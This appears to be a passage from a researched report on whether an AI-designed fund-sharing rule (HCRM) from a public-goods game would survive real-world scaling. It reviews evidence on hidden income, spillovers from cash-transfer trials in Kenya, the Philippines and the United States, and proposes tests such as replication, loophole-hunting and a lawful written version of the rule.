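HCRM has no short formula, so the arithmetic here uses a simpler rule in its place. This is the liberal egalitarian rule with a cut-off, so that anyone who gives less than half of their declared income gets nothing. As in the earlier example, the head has 10 coins, and the three tails have 4 each and give everything.

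| What the head declares and gives | Head's payout | Head's total | Each tail's payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 10, gives 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Declares 10, gives 2 | 0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Declares 10, gives 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Declares 4, gives 2 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| Declares 2, gives 2 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 |

An honest head can't earn more than 10 coins in this example. A head who hides 8 coins and gives the other 2 earns 13.6, because the rule treats them as a poor person who has given everything. The penalty for free riding doesn't apply to them, and each tail gets 1.9 coins less than if the head had given the same 2 coins without hiding the rest.

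If all players could hide money, they would each declare only the amount they gave. Each would then appear to have contributed 100 percent, and the formula would divide the fund equally, which is the strict egalitarian rule that HCRM beat by the widest margin. HCRM might not divide the fund quite equally, because it uses the number of coins contributed as well as the share. But it could not tell a generous poor player from a rich one who was hiding money.

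Real tax offices receive reports of wages from employers and interest from banks, as well as people's own declarations. The US tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of wages when employers withhold tax, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. Under a rule like HCRM, employees would therefore face the full penalty, while many self-employed people could avoid it. The rule would move money from people with visible income to people with hidden income, which none of the players voted for.

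In the game, the endowment is what a player could give, but even accurate income records show only what people earn, not what they could earn. Someone who could earn 10 coins and chooses to work half the time looks the same in those records as someone who can earn only 5. The economist James Mirrlees built a theory of income tax around this difficulty in 1971. A tax office applying HCRM would have to judge what each person was capable of earning, or accept that people could lower their apparent endowment by working less.

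#### Honest mistakes, delays and exceptions

Mistakes by the office would matter too, because a cut-off can turn a small error into a large loss. Suppose a tail player with 4 coins contributes 2, while everyone else contributes everything. Under the stand-in rule, that player receives 4.6 coins. If the office wrongly records their income as 5 coins, their recorded contribution rate drops from 50 to 40 percent and they receive nothing. Under the plain liberal egalitarian formula, the same mistake would cost them only 0.8 coins. HCRM's payouts fall steeply but have no fixed cut-off, so the loss would probably lie between the two. A government could reduce these losses by flattening that slope, but this would also weaken the penalty that sets HCRM apart from its rivals.

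Delay would also weaken the rule, because players learned from HCRM's payouts, round by round, that giving was worthwhile. If a tax office settled accounts once a year, ten rounds would take ten years, and many people's incomes would change in the meantime. The office could explain the rule to people instead, but nobody has tested that.

Caseworkers and appeal judges, like the human referees in the game, may be reluctant to enforce the full penalty, for instance on a family that gave too little in a bad year. Many of their exceptions would be justified. But if people came to expect exceptions, they would have less reason to contribute, much as the Kenyan teachers had less reason to fear losing their jobs. Rich people could also organize against the rule, as the Kenyan union did against short contracts, whereas the head player in the game could only stop giving.

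### Letting software do the work

People often argue that software would remove many of these problems, such as staff playing favourites, losing interest or chasing loan targets. Mitchell and colleagues note that delegation risk would be minimal in a text-message campaign, where contacting one more person costs no more than contacting the last. If No Lean Season could have sent its offer automatically to every eligible phone, the officers' preferences would have mattered much less.

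There is good evidence that technology can improve how governments deliver payments at scale. In a 2016 study, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar evaluated biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced them in randomly chosen areas with a total population of about 19 million. Payments for public work became faster and more predictable. Workers' earnings from the scheme rose by about a quarter without a matching rise in government spending, because officials and middlemen took less. These benefits appeared even though the government ran the system itself and only about half of payments in those areas used it after two years.

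Stricter checks can also exclude people. The same researchers later studied a biometric identity check at ration shops in Jharkhand, another Indian state. The check by itself didn't reduce the amount of food that went missing, but people who hadn't linked an identity number to their account received about 10 percent less on average, and some of them received nothing.

Uniform delivery also repeats any error in the method across many cases. From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared benefit claims with annual tax records, often by spreading a year's income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and so to have claimed too much. The government unlawfully demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned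 the method. A careless caseworker could have made the same error, but would have affected far fewer people. A rule that compares contributions with income over short periods, as HCRM does, would be exposed to the same kind of mistake.

Software also can't check what nobody records. Evidence Action's enrolment software stopped staff from registering anyone who said they were under 18, and staff checked identity cards as well. In January 2019 a truck fell onto a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five belonged to households in the programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17. An independent investigation judged the safeguards robust but concluded that they couldn't stop an adult from passing the money to a teenager. (Evidence Action found no sign in its trials that the programme had increased underage migration overall.)

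A government that automated HCRM would therefore still need inspectors to find hidden income. If it judged them by the number of cases they closed, they would be tempted, like the loan officers, to choose the quick ones. An employee's records take minutes to check and a cash business can take weeks, so the inspectors would spend most of their time on employees, who have the least to hide.

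## Cash transfers and the effects on people outside the programme

A large policy can produce a different result from its pilot even when it is delivered exactly as designed, because it also affects people who aren't enrolled. Families who receive cash grants buy more, which can raise their neighbours' earnings or the price of their neighbours' food. Help with job applications can get one person hired in place of another. Economists call these effects spillovers. Small trials usually miss them, and sometimes spillovers also distort what a trial measures.

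### Jobseekers competing for the same jobs

Many trials compare people who received a policy with similar people nearby who didn't. If the policy affects both groups, then:

measured difference = effect on participants − spillover on their neighbours

When the neighbours lose out, the spillover is negative and the trial overstates the benefit. When they gain, the trial understates it.

A French programme is a clear case of the first kind. In 2007 the labour ministry began hiring private agencies to counsel young graduates who couldn't find stable work. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, evaluated the programme in 235 local labour markets. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers in each area who would be offered counselling, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and then randomly chose the individuals. The areas at zero showed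 what happens without the programme, so the researchers could measure its effects on participants and on their neighbours separately.

After eight months, jobseekers offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than jobseekers in the same areas who weren't offered it, according to J-PAL's summary. But those who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than jobseekers in areas without the programme. Compared with jobseekers in areas without the programme, those offered it were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have long-term work, a difference that could be chance. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported the full 2.5 points as the benefit.

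In an area with 1,000 eligible jobseekers, half of them offered counselling, the 2.5-point difference between the two groups suggests 12 or 13 extra people in work. Compared with areas without the programme, though, the estimates imply 2 more people in work among the 500 offered counselling and 10 or 11 fewer among the other 500. Counselling probably didn't destroy jobs, and the estimates are too noisy to show that it did, but they are consistent with a programme that mostly changed who got the jobs.

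Only 35 percent of those with an offer enrolled. If those who didn't enrol lost as much as their neighbours without an offer, the people who enrolled gained about 5 percentage points, and could honestly report that counselling had worked for them. Displacement was worst where competition for jobs was strongest. There, jobseekers without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than jobseekers in areas without the programme. After a year, people with an offer no longer had an advantage over their neighbours without one.

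### Cash grants in rural Kenya

Spillovers can also make a policy better than it looks. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-time grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The grants came from GiveDirectly, a charity co-founded by Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers. Households qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, as about a third did. The grant equalled 75 percent of a recipient household's typical annual spending.

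The researchers divided 653 villages into 68 groups by location. They randomly assigned 33 groups to be "high-saturation", with grants in two-thirds of the villages, and 35 to be "low-saturation", with grants in one-third. In a village with grants, every eligible household received one. Both whether a village received grants and how much money went to the villages around it were random. At the programme's peak, a year's grants equalled about 16 percent of annual output in the treated areas, a larger local boost than most government programmes provide.

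About a year and a half after the grants began, both recipient households and households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the programme. In dollars adjusted for local prices, spending rose by $339 a year for recipients and $335 for non-recipients. Non-recipients' incomes had risen by about $225, mostly from wages, as recipients spent their grants at local businesses. The non-recipients weren't borrowing more or living on gifts.

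A trial that only compared villages with grants to villages without them would have missed the effect on those businesses, because their revenue rose in both. In that comparison, revenue was about $30 per household lower in villages with grants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the full analysis, which accounts for money arriving nearby, revenue rose by an estimated 65 percent in villages with grants and 48 percent in villages without them.

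The team tracked the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month and found that they rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the most money was arriving. One possible reason is that businesses could serve more customers with what they already had. The average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, and a village grain mill can grind more maize without a new machine or another worker.

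#### How large was the multiplier?

Egger and colleagues estimate a local multiplier of 2.5, meaning that each dollar of grants added about $2.50 to the area's output over 29 months. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Recipients spent roughly 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. That money became income for their neighbours, and if they also spent 76 percent of it locally, and so on, the total is:

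0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

The answer depends heavily on how much people spend locally. At 50 cents in the dollar, the multiplier would be 1.

The multiplier estimate of 2.5 has a standard error of about 1.4, so the data can't firmly rule out a value below 1 (p = 0.14). The estimate also implies a remarkably large effect on non-recipients, since an extra $335 for each of about 55,000 households comes to $18 million a year, nearly as much as the roughly $20 million that donors had given to the recipients.

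The result also depends on how far the effects of a grant reach. Egger and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose the distance, and for almost all outcomes they ended up counting only grants within 2 km. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (Park, 2026) tested this choice using the random assignment. If only grants within 2 km matter, chance differences in grants further away should not predict outcomes among households with the same amount of grant money nearby. The paper found that these differences did predict spending, income and assets.

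With a radius of 4 to 6 km, recipients' gains hardly change, but non-recipients' extra spending falls from $335 to $225 a year. Their extra income falls from $225 to $81 and is no longer statistically significant. The multiplier drops to 1.6, with a standard error of 1.1. Even the wider radius fails one of Park's tests for spending and assets, so these estimates aren't conclusive either.

Some effects may reach every village in the region, in which case comparing those villages cannot detect them. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), a team that includes three of the original researchers, estimated these effects with a model of the local economy in *Slack and Economic Development*. In the model, the multiplier is 1.5 and prices rise by 1.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A simple comparison of villages would understate the income gains by about 40 percent, and more careful methods might still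 miss 20 percent.

A multiplier of around 1.5 is therefore a safer working figure than 2.5. The evidence that non-recipients gained is stronger than the evidence on how much they gained, because Park's analysis still shows a clear increase in their spending.

Other cash trials haven't consistently found such gains. An earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, by Haushofer and Shapiro, gave grants to half of the eligible households in each treated village. Three years later, recipients' neighbours appeared to be worse off than households in villages without grants. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) discusses this trial and argues that comparing recipients with either group doesn't give "the" effect of cash, because the effect depends on how many people nearby also receive it. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) found no detectable effect of small grants on ineligible households and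 no clear pattern for large ones, though the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

### When food prices rise

Cash transfers can raise prices by increasing demand, and people who receive no cash then pay more without having more to spend. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studied this in about 200 Mexican villages, which the government randomly assigned to receive cash, monthly boxes of food, or neither. The aid was worth about 200 pesos ($20) a month, and 89 percent of households qualified. Both kinds of aid raise demand by making people better off, but the boxes also bring more food into the village.

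The boxes lowered the prices of the foods they contained by 3.7 percent, while cash had no detectable effect on prices on average. In the less developed villages, which were poorer, smaller or more remote, cash raised total income by about 10 percent and food prices by about 1.5 percent. If all prices had risen by 1.5 percent, a household with 10 percent more money could have bought about 8.4 percent more. The loss is small for a recipient, but a household outside the programme would have faced the higher prices without the extra money. Families that sold food gained from the higher prices.

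Remote villages have few shops, and bringing in extra stock is expensive. Cunha and colleagues found signs that weak competition and poor links to outside markets both contributed to the price effects. They estimate that giving these villages food boxes instead of cash lowered prices enough to give consumers an extra benefit worth about 14 percent of the aid, though the estimate is imprecise.

The consequences in the Philippines were more serious. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examines a national programme that pays poor families. The programme raised the price of perishable foods in some markets. Among young children whose families received nothing, stunting (being very short for one's age, a sign of long-term poor nutrition) rose by 11 percentage points, from roughly 32 to 43 percent. Many of the families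 of these children were also poor, because the income limit for the programme was only about $2.15 per person per day.

The World Bank (2019) reports that severe stunting fell by 40 percent among children in the programme. A trial that compared them with other children in the same villages would have made the harm to those other children look like an extra benefit of the programme.

An 11-point rise is surprisingly large, given that Egger and colleagues cite price increases of 5 to 7 percent for protein-rich foods and smaller ones for other products. The exact size of the effect is therefore somewhat doubtful, but the pattern fits the explanation. The harm was greater in remote villages and where the programme added more to village income, and it was still present after two and a half years. According to a World Bank presentation on the study, only perishable foods became more expensive,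 which makes sense because traders can't easily bring them from far away.

The size of the programme can't explain why the results in Kenya and the Philippines differed so much. According to the working-paper version, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, the typical Philippine village gained about 15 percent in income, close to the 16 percent of output in Kenya. But the Philippine payments were regular and came with conditions on schooling and health visits, unlike those in Kenya. The two places also differed in which foods people bought and how easily more of them could be produced. Egger and colleagues leave the contrast for future research.

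Economists also disagree about why prices often rise so little. Kim and VanVuren give two explanations: the idle capacity that Walker and colleagues describe, and openness, which lets villages buy more goods from larger markets without pushing up the local price. Both give reason for caution about a national programme, because idle shops and mills eventually become busy, and a country can't draw on the rest of its own economy in the way a village can. In the model by Walker and colleagues, multipliers are somewhat smaller for larger transfers, and they are smaller in cities, where businesses are already busier, than in rural areas.

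### Large cash trials in the United States

Kenyan results raised hopes for cash payments elsewhere, as did small American pilots. Stockton, California, gave 125 residents $500 a month from 2019. After a year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs had risen by 12 percentage points, against 5 points in the comparison group. Larger trials have been less encouraging.

The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on work in 2024. The people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments. Their stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second. A companion study found no improvement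 in physical health.

Baby's First Years gave 1,000 low-income mothers in four American metropolitan areas either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. Researchers initially reported that babies in the $333 group showed more high-frequency brain activity, a result that attracted wide attention. But when the children were four, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in brain activity, language, self-control or behaviour. During the pandemic, the government gave large payments to families in both groups, which may have made a difference harder to detect.

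In a trial in Compton, California, reported in 2024, payments averaging about $500 a month reduced debt and made housing more secure, but also lowered earnings, mainly among people who had worked part-time. Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave low-income Americans a single payment of $500 or $2,000 during the pandemic. They found no improvement in financial, mental or physical well-being over the next 15 weeks, although the experts they surveyed had predicted clear gains.

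The money still helped the people who received it. A person who receives $12,000 a year and earns $1,500 less has $10,500 more to spend, along with some extra free time. But the payments didn't bring the lasting improvements in health or child development that many supporters had expected.

Scale did not cause this disappointment. The American trials were well run, and a thousand recipients among millions of residents were too few to affect prices or wages. No government had taken over a successful programme and diluted it. The gap between Stockton and the later trials may partly reflect chance in a sample of 125 people, and the gap between Kenya and the United States is mostly a matter of external validity. In a 2025 follow-up to the Kenyan experiment, researchers found that the grants had cut infant deaths by nearly half. Where mothers lack money for food, rest and a hospital birth, cash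 can remove the immediate obstacle. An American family with $30,000 a year faces different obstacles, which $333 a month may not remove.

A large programme would have effects that these trials couldn't measure, and some could be favourable. Employers might raise wages if millions of people worked slightly less, and recipients' spending would create some jobs. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar combinations of other states and found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that extra spending in the state offset any tendency to work less. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars, and Alaskans don't pay for it through an income tax.

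### What the game left out

HCRM's players divided their fund in an economy of four people, with no shops, employers, prices or outsiders. The growth factor was fixed, and nobody could leave. Changing any of these conditions could alter the result, though not always for the worse.

#### The growth factor

The game's growth factor was 1.6 no matter how much the players paid in. (The match with Park's multiplier is a coincidence. In Kenya, the extra output came from people spending donors' money, while in the game the computer added coins.) A tax that pays for vaccination or a needed road may return more than 1.6 times its cost, while one that only moves money between people creates no surplus of its own and loses some of the money to administration.

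The tax office example, with 10 coins for the head and 4 for each tail, can show how much this matters. Under the same stand-in for HCRM, the totals for one round are:

| Growth factor | Each player's total if all give everything | Each tail's total if the head gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 2.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |

A head who gives nothing keeps 10 coins, so giving everything leaves the head better off only if the growth factor is above about 1.8. At a factor of 1.0, the tails gain only what the head loses, and if the head gives nothing, the fund returns what the tails put in. A lower growth factor would weaken cooperation and increase conflict over the rule, and a higher one would do the opposite. Because returns usually shrink as a government spends more on the same thing, a factor measured in a small project is likely to be too high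 for a national one.

#### Prices and the source of the money

In the game, a coin was worth the same whatever the other players did. But in an economy, a rule that gives poor people more money increases demand for what they buy, such as food and rented housing. If sellers can easily supply more, prices stay low and people outside the programme may gain too, as in Kenya. Otherwise, prices rise and part of each payout goes to landlords and shopkeepers, so the poor gain less than the full value of their payouts.

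The Kenyan multiplier can't be applied directly to a redistribution rule, because the Kenyan money came from donors outside the area, while a national fund takes its money from people who would have spent some of it themselves. If the payers would have spent 60 cents of each dollar locally and the recipients spend 76, moving a dollar adds only 16 cents of local spending in the first round. If later rounds work as before, the total is 0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.67 dollars, instead of the 3.2 dollars generated when the money comes from outside. If both groups would spend the same share locally, moving the money adds nothing. Where businesses are already at full capacity, the extra demand would mainly raise prices.

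#### People without a vote

Everyone affected by HCRM's payouts was a player and could vote. In the Philippines, the people who lost most were small children outside the programme. Training an AI system to win participants' votes would not have penalised it for harming these children or rewarded it for benefits to outsiders, like those in Kenya. Leaving outsiders out of the score could therefore make a rule look either better or worse than it is.

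A national rule leaves fewer people outside, so the spillovers fall on participants instead. If a regional pilot helped its members win jobs from other residents, they might vote for it enthusiastically, but they would lose that advantage once everyone had joined. In a lecture on social protection, Miguel (2025) also lists effects on politics, social norms and the likelihood of armed conflict. The union campaign over Kenya's contract teachers was one such political effect.

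#### Leaving, joining and earning less

In the game, a rich player could keep all 10 coins by refusing to contribute, which taxpayers can't legally do. Compulsion could therefore bring in more money than HCRM collected. But if the law makes everyone contribute the same share of income, HCRM has no free riders to penalize, and the liberal egalitarian formula divides the fund equally. People would still choose how much to earn and where to live, which players in the game couldn't do, so the experiments didn't test either choice.

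How many people would leave depends on who they are and how far they have to go. Cristobal Young and colleagues found in 2016 that about 2.4 percent of American millionaires moved to another state each year, slightly less than the 2.9 percent of the general population. But when Denmark cut taxes for highly paid foreign workers in the early 1990s, their number roughly doubled. A city that adopted an AI-designed rule on its own would risk losing a larger share of its rich residents than a country would, so a local trial might overstate how many would leave under a national policy.

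People can also move in. Suppose two newcomers with 4 coins each join the group in the example, where the growth factor is 1.6 and everyone contributes all their coins. The fund rises from 35.2 to 48 coins, but six people now share it, so each payout falls from 8.8 to 8.0. The original tails would still get more than the 6.4 coins each they would get without the head's money, but every further newcomer with 4 coins would bring their payout closer to that level.

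## Tests an AI-designed policy should pass before it is used

The people who voted for HCRM played in fixed groups and could not hide their incomes. Before applying the rule to millions of people, a government would need to find out what happens when those conditions change. Seven tests, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, would catch most of the problems that made earlier policies fail.

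Researchers who study scaling already recommend four of the seven tests: independent replication, a field trial under ordinary conditions, measurement of spillovers, and evaluation during the roll-out. The other three are inferred from weaknesses in the HCRM and AI Economist experiments: trying the rule in a harder version of the game, paying players to exploit it, and testing a version that officials can explain and lawfully apply. No published standard appears to require all three.

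### Option C thinking

To address voltage drops, where a policy's effect shrinks at scale, List proposes planning the first trial around the conditions of the eventual programme. An ordinary trial, or "A/B test" in List's terms, often compares the best possible version of a policy with no policy. List adds a further version, Option C, delivered with the staff, money and supervision that a government would really have. List suggests that researchers ask, "what extra information do I need beyond demonstrating that it works?"

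List's VoxDev article *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025) gives the example of a programme in which visitors coach parents at home. A country can't staff such a programme with only its best visitors, so the first trial should hire the kind of people who would normally apply. A few will be excellent anyway, which lets researchers compare strong and weak visitors within one trial.

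List also traces the steps through which the visits are meant to work. Parents have to change their beliefs, have the means to act on them, know what to do, and do it, and then the child has to respond. If each of the five steps preserved 90 percent of the effect in a new place, 59 percent would be left (0.9⁵). List therefore puts more trust in policies that depend on fewer steps.

Some failures are easy to foresee if someone looks for them. In Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List describe a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy but saved none at scale, because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. The engineers could have tested it with the settings that customers actually chose.

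Option C makes the first trial more expensive. Al-Ubaydli and List worry that funders will then avoid risk by giving the money to famous professors at elite universities. A cheap best-case trial still makes sense for most new ideas, since an idea that fails under ideal conditions needs no further testing, but HCRM has already had its best-case trial.

*How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?* (Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues, 2020; in print 2021) makes twelve proposals for researchers, policymakers, funders and other stakeholders. It builds on a 2019 model by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, who advised governments to wait until a policy has at least a 95 percent chance of being effective, and to pay for the replications needed to establish this. They wanted researchers to list the parts of a programme that nobody may drop, and to explain to staff why the programme works. They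 also recommended measuring the effect again at full scale, by experiment if possible.

They recommend giving the original researchers an important part in the roll-out, which may well keep the programme closer to its design. But a ministry that will eventually run the programme alone needs to know how well it works without those researchers.

### Programmes that kept their effects after redesign

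Mindspark, learning software that adjusts its exercises to each pupil's level, is a well-measured example of a programme redesigned for scale in Indian schools. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017) tested it at after-school centres in a city, where a lottery gave some pupils vouchers to attend. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.36 SD higher in mathematics and 0.22 SD in Hindi.

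After-school centres would be hard to provide everywhere, so the next version moved Mindspark into the timetable of government schools. Each school in the programme got a computer lab and a local person to run it. A trial with the government of Rajasthan covered 80 schools and about 6,500 pupils, according to J-PAL. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports gains of 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi after 18 months, and describes the programme as cost-effective.

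The second trial took four times as long to produce gains that look similar, and its mathematics gain per month was only about a seventh of the original. The redesign therefore kept a worthwhile effect but not the original rate of learning. Muralidharan and Singh also found that pupils' gains were proportional to their time on the software, which gave managers an easy way to spot problems. Use fell in the third year, when the schools had fewer lab staff, and recovered after managers noticed the drop and worked with the schools. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that the software was running in more than 2,200 government schools by 2024–25.

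The Indian charity Pratham developed Teaching at the Right Level, a method that groups children by what they can already read or calculate instead of by age. It worked well with volunteers and Pratham's own staff, but early attempts to have government teachers use it during the school year largely failed. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues described two redesigned versions in 2017. In Haryana, the state set aside a daily hour for the method and had its own officials supervise it. Hindi scores rose by about 0.15 SD, but mathematics scores did not change. The Uttar Pradesh version relied more on the charity and had a larger effect. Pratham staff ran short, intensive camps inside government schools, which raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 SD.

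Phone tutoring is the clearest case of an effect that held up. While schools were closed in 2020, Noam Angrist and colleagues tested weekly calls and text messages to families in Botswana and found a gain of 0.12 SD. They then tested phone tutoring in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda, where the average gain was 0.30 to 0.35 SD. In some of these trials, the researchers randomly assigned either government teachers or charity instructors to make the calls, and the results were similar. A phone call is easy to copy exactly, which probably helped. But many children in the comparison groups had little teaching at the time, so the gain might be smaller when schools are open.

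These programmes are well known because they succeeded, so they can't show how often redesign works. In each case, though, researchers changed the programme to suit the organization that would run it and then measured the effect again.

### A local fund as an example

Suppose a government wants to help poorer households save and is considering HCRM as the rule for local funds of 125 households. Each household may pay in up to 10 percent of its yearly income. The government adds 60 pence to every pound, which reproduces the game's growth factor of 1.6, and the rule divides the total at the end of the year. The country's current matched savings accounts return each household's own payment plus 60 percent, as the libertarian rule does in the game.

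Each fund has 25 households at each of five incomes: £10,000, £15,000, £20,000, £32,000 and £60,000. The calculation again replaces HCRM with the liberal egalitarian rule and a cut-off at half, here applied to the percentage of its limit that each household pays. If everyone pays the full 10 percent, the fund grows to £548,000 and each household receives £4,384. The poorest households each paid in £1,000 and would have received only £1,600 from an account.

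### 1. A written claim and an independent replication

Before collecting any data, the government and its researchers should write down what they expect the rule to do, for whom, and compared with what. Otherwise they can later pick whichever outcome looks best. For the local funds, they could predict that households earning £15,000 or less will spend at least £400 more a year than similar households with matched accounts.

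In a separate laboratory test, HCRM should win a majority of votes against the liberal egalitarian formula. It should also win a majority against that formula with a minimum contribution, a combination it has never been tested against. A team with no stake in HCRM should run both contests with enough votes to detect a modest lead.

The reason for requiring a second trial is simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance, before any trial, that a policy works. A good trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5 percent chance of a favourable false positive. After one success:

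chance that the policy works = 0.8 × p ÷ (0.8 × p + 0.025 × (1 − p))

If one idea in ten works, which is roughly the record of the American education trials, p is 0.1 and the result is 78 percent. A second success raises it to 99 percent, past the 95 percent that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues ask for. If the second trial fails, the chance drops to 42 percent. (This is the chance that there is some effect. It could still be too small to matter.)

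Supplee, Ammerman and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Open Science Practices in Scaling Evidence-Based Prevention Programs*, point out that the winner's curse gets worse as more teams work separately, so more research doesn't automatically help. They prefer coordinated replication and describe a scheme that gives researchers a reason to take part. The original team posts its paper but promises not to submit it to a journal. It then invites other teams to repeat the experiment under a plan registered in advance, and they all publish the results together, whether or not the effect appears again.

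If HCRM can't beat the simple formula with a minimum contribution, the government should drop HCRM, but it could still put the formula through the remaining tests.

### 2. A harder version of the game

Researchers should next test whether cooperation depends on the game's small groups and visible, unearned incomes. HCRM can't handle bigger groups as it is, because its network accepts information about exactly four players. Researchers would have to train a new network or write a formula that imitates the old one, and either would be a new rule whose popularity nobody has measured.

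Players should then face four changes: groups of 50, incomes earned by working on a task, the option to under-report income, and the right to leave. Researchers should introduce each change separately and then all four together, to tell which one causes a problem. At the price Balaguer and colleagues paid per player, 40 groups of 50 would cost about $48,500. Six versions of the game, including one without any of the changes, would cost about $290,000.

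The right to leave could be the most damaging change. In the local fund, a household earning £60,000 pays in £6,000 and gets back £4,384, so it would do better to stay out. Its departure lowers everyone else's payout:

| Households still in the fund | Payout to each | Who pays in more than they get back |
|---|---|---|
| All five income groups | £4,384 | Those earning £60,000 |
| All except those earning £60,000 | £3,080 | Those earning £32,000 |
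| Those earning £20,000 or less | £2,400 | Nobody |

The fund settles at 75 households. By then, compared with what their accounts would pay, it moves only £800 a year from each household earning £20,000 to each household earning £10,000, which a government could do with a tax credit.

The outcome is worse if people who leave can open a matched account. Every household that pays in more than the fund's average is then better off leaving, and the average falls each time one does. The households earning £32,000 and £60,000 leave first, followed by those earning £20,000 and then £15,000. Only the poorest remain, and they receive £1,600, the same as they would from an account.

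Real people might stay because of habit or a sense of fairness, so the test needs human players. Researchers should count anyone who leaves as a vote against the rule, because otherwise it could win unanimously among the few who remain. The project should stop if, with all four changes in place, the poorest players earn no more than they would from individual accounts, or if the rule loses the vote.

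### 3. Players paid to exploit the rule

People playing a half-hour game have little reason to search for loopholes, but people with money at stake hire accountants to find them. Software companies address a similar problem by paying outsiders who find security flaws. A government could give the full rule to tax advisers, benefits advisers and self-employed people, and let them keep part of the money they extract from a test fund. AI agents could also search for loopholes at little cost. Honest players should take part in the same funds so that researchers can measure how much each loophole costs them.

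The example rule has at least three loopholes:

- **Splitting a household.** A couple earning £20,000 registers as two members earning £10,000 each. They pay in the same £2,000 but collect two payouts, about £8,700 instead of £4,384.
- **Moving income between periods.** Suppose the fund settles every quarter. A consultant earning £60,000 sends every invoice in March and skips that quarter's payment. In each of the other quarters, the consultant reports £10 of income and pays in £1. The three payouts come to about £3,200 a year, for £3.
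- **Hiding income.** A household earning £60,000 declares £10,000, pays in £1,000 and receives £4,320.

The first two come from paying members based on what percentage of their limit they give, whatever the limit is. Virtual players could not have found them, because the game fixed both the number of players and their incomes.

Designers can close some loopholes, but each repair has side effects. If a couple counts as one member, someone has to check who lives together. Using yearly income blocks the consultant's trick, but members then wait longer to see what their payments earned. The attackers should try again after every repair.

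Hidden income is the hardest problem to fix. If all 25 of the richest households hid theirs and those earning £32,000 left, honest members would get £2,200 each, £200 less than if the richest had stayed out. The project should stop if people could use a trick outside the laboratory, the trick leaves honest members worse off than the existing accounts would, and the only repair removes the feature that made the rule popular. Passing doesn't prove that the rule has no loopholes, so the government should keep paying for reports of them after launch.

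### 4. A version that officials can explain and lawfully apply

An appeal judge needs a written rule to check why a family received nothing, and a neural network doesn't provide one. After the trial with a shared pool of flowers, researchers replaced the AI manager with a one-line rule that did about as well. HCRM would need a similar replacement. For the fund, the rule could be: "Pay in at least half of your limit, or you receive nothing. Above that, your payout depends on the percentage you paid."

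Simplifying a policy can remove the part that made it work. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Designing Scalable and Generalizable Evaluations* (2025) describes a school farming programme in Liberia that combined lessons, demonstration farms and projects at home. Pupils learned more only when the programme also involved their parents, a component that had looked optional. The guide recommends testing different combinations to find the smallest package that still works. Players should therefore vote between the written version of HCRM and the original, and the written version should then go through the harder game and the search for loopholes again.

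Next, caseworkers should apply the written rule to a few hundred realistic files, some containing missing records, irregular incomes or mistakes. They should calculate each payout, explain it to the household and handle its appeal. Members should be able to say roughly what they would have received if they had paid in £100 more. People who can't work that out have no clear incentive to contribute, even if the formula would pay them more for doing so.

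Lawyers need to confirm that the agency has the power to take and share the money, and that the rule doesn't unlawfully disadvantage protected groups. European Union law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. Luo and colleagues add that existing protections against discrimination depend on tracing a decision to an identifiable person or body. If nobody recorded who chose the simulation's scenarios and outcomes, people harmed by the policy may have nothing to challenge. Luo and colleagues also warn that once officials put a simulated result on record, later models may use it as an established baseline.

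The project should stop if trained caseworkers often reach different payouts from the same file, if members can't tell how paying more would affect them, or if the changes needed to make the rule lawful remove its advantage.

### 5. A field trial run by the agency that would deliver the policy

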